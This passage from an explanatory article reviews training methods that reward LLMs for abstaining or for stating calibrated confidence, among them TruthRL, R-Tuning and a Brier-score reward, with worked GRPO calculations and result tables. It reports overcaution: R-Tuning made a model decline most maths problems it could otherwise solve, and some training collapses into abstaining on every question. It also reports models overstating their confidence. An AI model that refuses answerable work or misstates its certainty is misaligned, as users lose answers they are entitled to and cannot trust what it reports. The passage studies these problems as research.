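In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models also kept answering hard questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, and their scores fell well below zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes these models' abstention rate as nearly flat. It also cites a result in which GPT-4o appears to make the opposite mistake, abstaining on 47% of the questions even though it was told to answer whenever it was more than 10% sure.

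These models may have some sense of their own reliability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, closely tracked its error rate. However, when the prompt set a threshold, the model gave its confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

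One workaround is to have the model report its confidence and let ordinary software apply the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that this improved scores in the experiment with GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but that models tend to overstate their confidence.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Developers can't simply attach one to each question either, because the harm from an error depends on how the answer is used. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), gives the example of a birthday. A wrong date usually does no harm, but it could be serious if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a known penalty, but a product also needs a way to determine what the penalty should be.

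### Rewarding abstention in training

Training can make models guess less. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried this using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

In the earlier GRPO example, the model attempted one question eight times and gave two right answers, five wrong answers and one "I don't know". With a right-or-wrong reward, the abstention and the wrong answers all got an advantage of about −0.58. With TruthRL's reward, the eight rewards average −0.375, with a standard deviation of about 0.86. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.60, the abstention +0.44 and each wrong answer −0.73, so training makes abstaining more likely. If five attempts were right and two wrong, the abstention would get −0.44, and training would make abstaining less likely.

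The difference is greatest when the model can't answer at all. If seven attempts are wrong and one is an abstention, the model learns nothing from a right-or-wrong reward, but TruthRL gives the abstention an advantage of about +2.65.

Wei and colleagues trained two small open models on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. For comparison, they used *R-Tuning*, a form of supervised fine-tuning that samples 256 answers to each training question and teaches the model to reply "I don't know" if none is right. The table shows average closed-book results, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

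| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
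| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

TruthRL cut Llama's error share by more than 32 points and cost it about one right answer in every hundred questions. Qwen's errors fell by even more, but it lost about four right answers. (The abstract's drop from 43.5% to 19.4% is for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents, so it doesn't measure closed-book answers.)

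A high abstention rate isn't enough to make a model's answers more reliable. Llama abstained almost as often after R-Tuning as after TruthRL, but its answers after R-Tuning were no more reliable than before training. After TruthRL, it abstained much more selectively, which is good evidence that it learned something about which questions it could answer, though both models are small.

R-Tuning also made the model decline far too many questions outside the subjects used in training. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the tuned model declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Fine-tuning had probably damaged its mathematical ability as well, because a version fine-tuned on ordinary answers got only 16.3% right. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

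Developers can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on CRAG, this time with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
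|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining to answer from 0 to 0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also 6.1 right ones. This roughly matches the formula, under which the model should now also decline questions where its chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. Whether the model now declines too often depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

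### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention reward teaches a model to place each question above or below one threshold. Damani and colleagues instead train the model to state its confidence as a number alongside its answer. Their reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0 (the *Brier term*).

Suppose the model says it is 80% confident in its answer. If the answer is right, the Brier term is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If the answer is wrong, the Brier term is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the reward is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

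If answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, stating 80% confidence earns 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.32 on average. Stating 100% earns 0.20, while the honest figure of 60% earns 0.36, which is the maximum. In general, a model that honestly states the probability *p* that its answer is right earns *p*² on average. The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating that probability honestly.

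Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a worthless answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs of text, so this was not a closed-book test, but in two-thirds of cases some or all of the necessary evidence was missing. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table gives the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. An error of 0.10 means the two differ by ten percentage points on average.

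| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with the right-or-wrong reward. On unfamiliar sets, it halved the calibration error but left a large gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. A system that answered whenever the model stated 80% confidence could let through many more errors than its designer expected. On these sets, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

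Calibration doesn't always get worse on new subjects. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, its calibration error was 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.17 on the other sets. Calibration results can also be misleading, depending on the subjects a test covers. After training with a right-or-wrong reward, Qwen2.5-7B stated 85–100% confidence in almost every answer. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because about 90% of its answers there were right, but its confidence hardly varied from question to question.

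Asking a model to think about its uncertainty does not replace the training. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The table allows a fair comparison of the two kinds of reward, at least for calibration. Its abstention reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which is TruthRL's scale shifted and halved. On the same tests, the model trained with the confidence reward judged its chances of being right more accurately than the model trained with the abstention reward. But Damani and colleagues told the abstention-trained model never to abstain during these tests, so the results don't show which method would lead to fewer false statements. TruthRL's closed-book results don't show this either, because they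 come from different training questions and mostly different tests.

The confidence reward never teaches a model to stay silent, because even a poor answer earns a little more than nothing on average. The user still sees a false answer, even if it is marked "confidence: 20%". Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore warnings about low confidence. *KARL* (2026) similarly says that some other methods that reward good confidence judgements but have no explicit way to abstain often leave hallucination rates high.

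### Rewards that depend on the question

TruthRL gives the same reward for every abstention, including one on a question the model could easily have answered. Wei and colleagues tried giving a larger reward for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 samples. With retrieved documents, Llama's average score, measured as right answers minus wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the score fell because the labels marking these questions stayed fixed while the model's knowledge changed during training.

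Several methods from 2026 set the reward more flexibly. *REIN* (2026) penalizes an abstention if another of the model's current attempts at the same question was right. The penalty therefore adjusts as the model learns, but the method may count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that is right one time in ten will get at least one of eight attempts right about 57% of the time, and *REIN* would then discourage it from abstaining.

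For search agents, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward for abstaining on how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly. Leaving aside some adjustments, the reward is 0.9 if that version was right 10% of the time and 0.2 if it was right 80% of the time.

Another approach makes the threshold adjustable after training. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user states a risk level *t* between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. If right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. In principle, this would give each user the right amount of caution. However, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which the model's decisions were insensitive to *t* even after reinforcement learning with *t* in the prompt. The paper also cites an experiment in which training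 a separate model for each penalty worked better than training one model to adapt to them all.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets the model abstain at any point in its reasoning trace, for a fixed reward. This could help with traces in which doubt turns into false certainty, such as gpt-oss-20b's trace about John Mylopoulos, though the model would still have to recognize when to stop.

Training can also push a model to abstain on every question. Once all eight attempts at a question are abstentions, GRPO makes no adjustment, so the model gets no signal to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

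Users may dislike even well-judged abstentions. After TruthRL training, Llama declined nearly half of the closed-book questions, and people who want an answer may switch to a chatbot that guesses. The trials can't show how many would, because they compare answers with a reference and don't measure users' preferences. Adding a clarification can make an abstention more useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to do this after a refusal, which for PGGB might mean asking where the user had seen the abbreviation.
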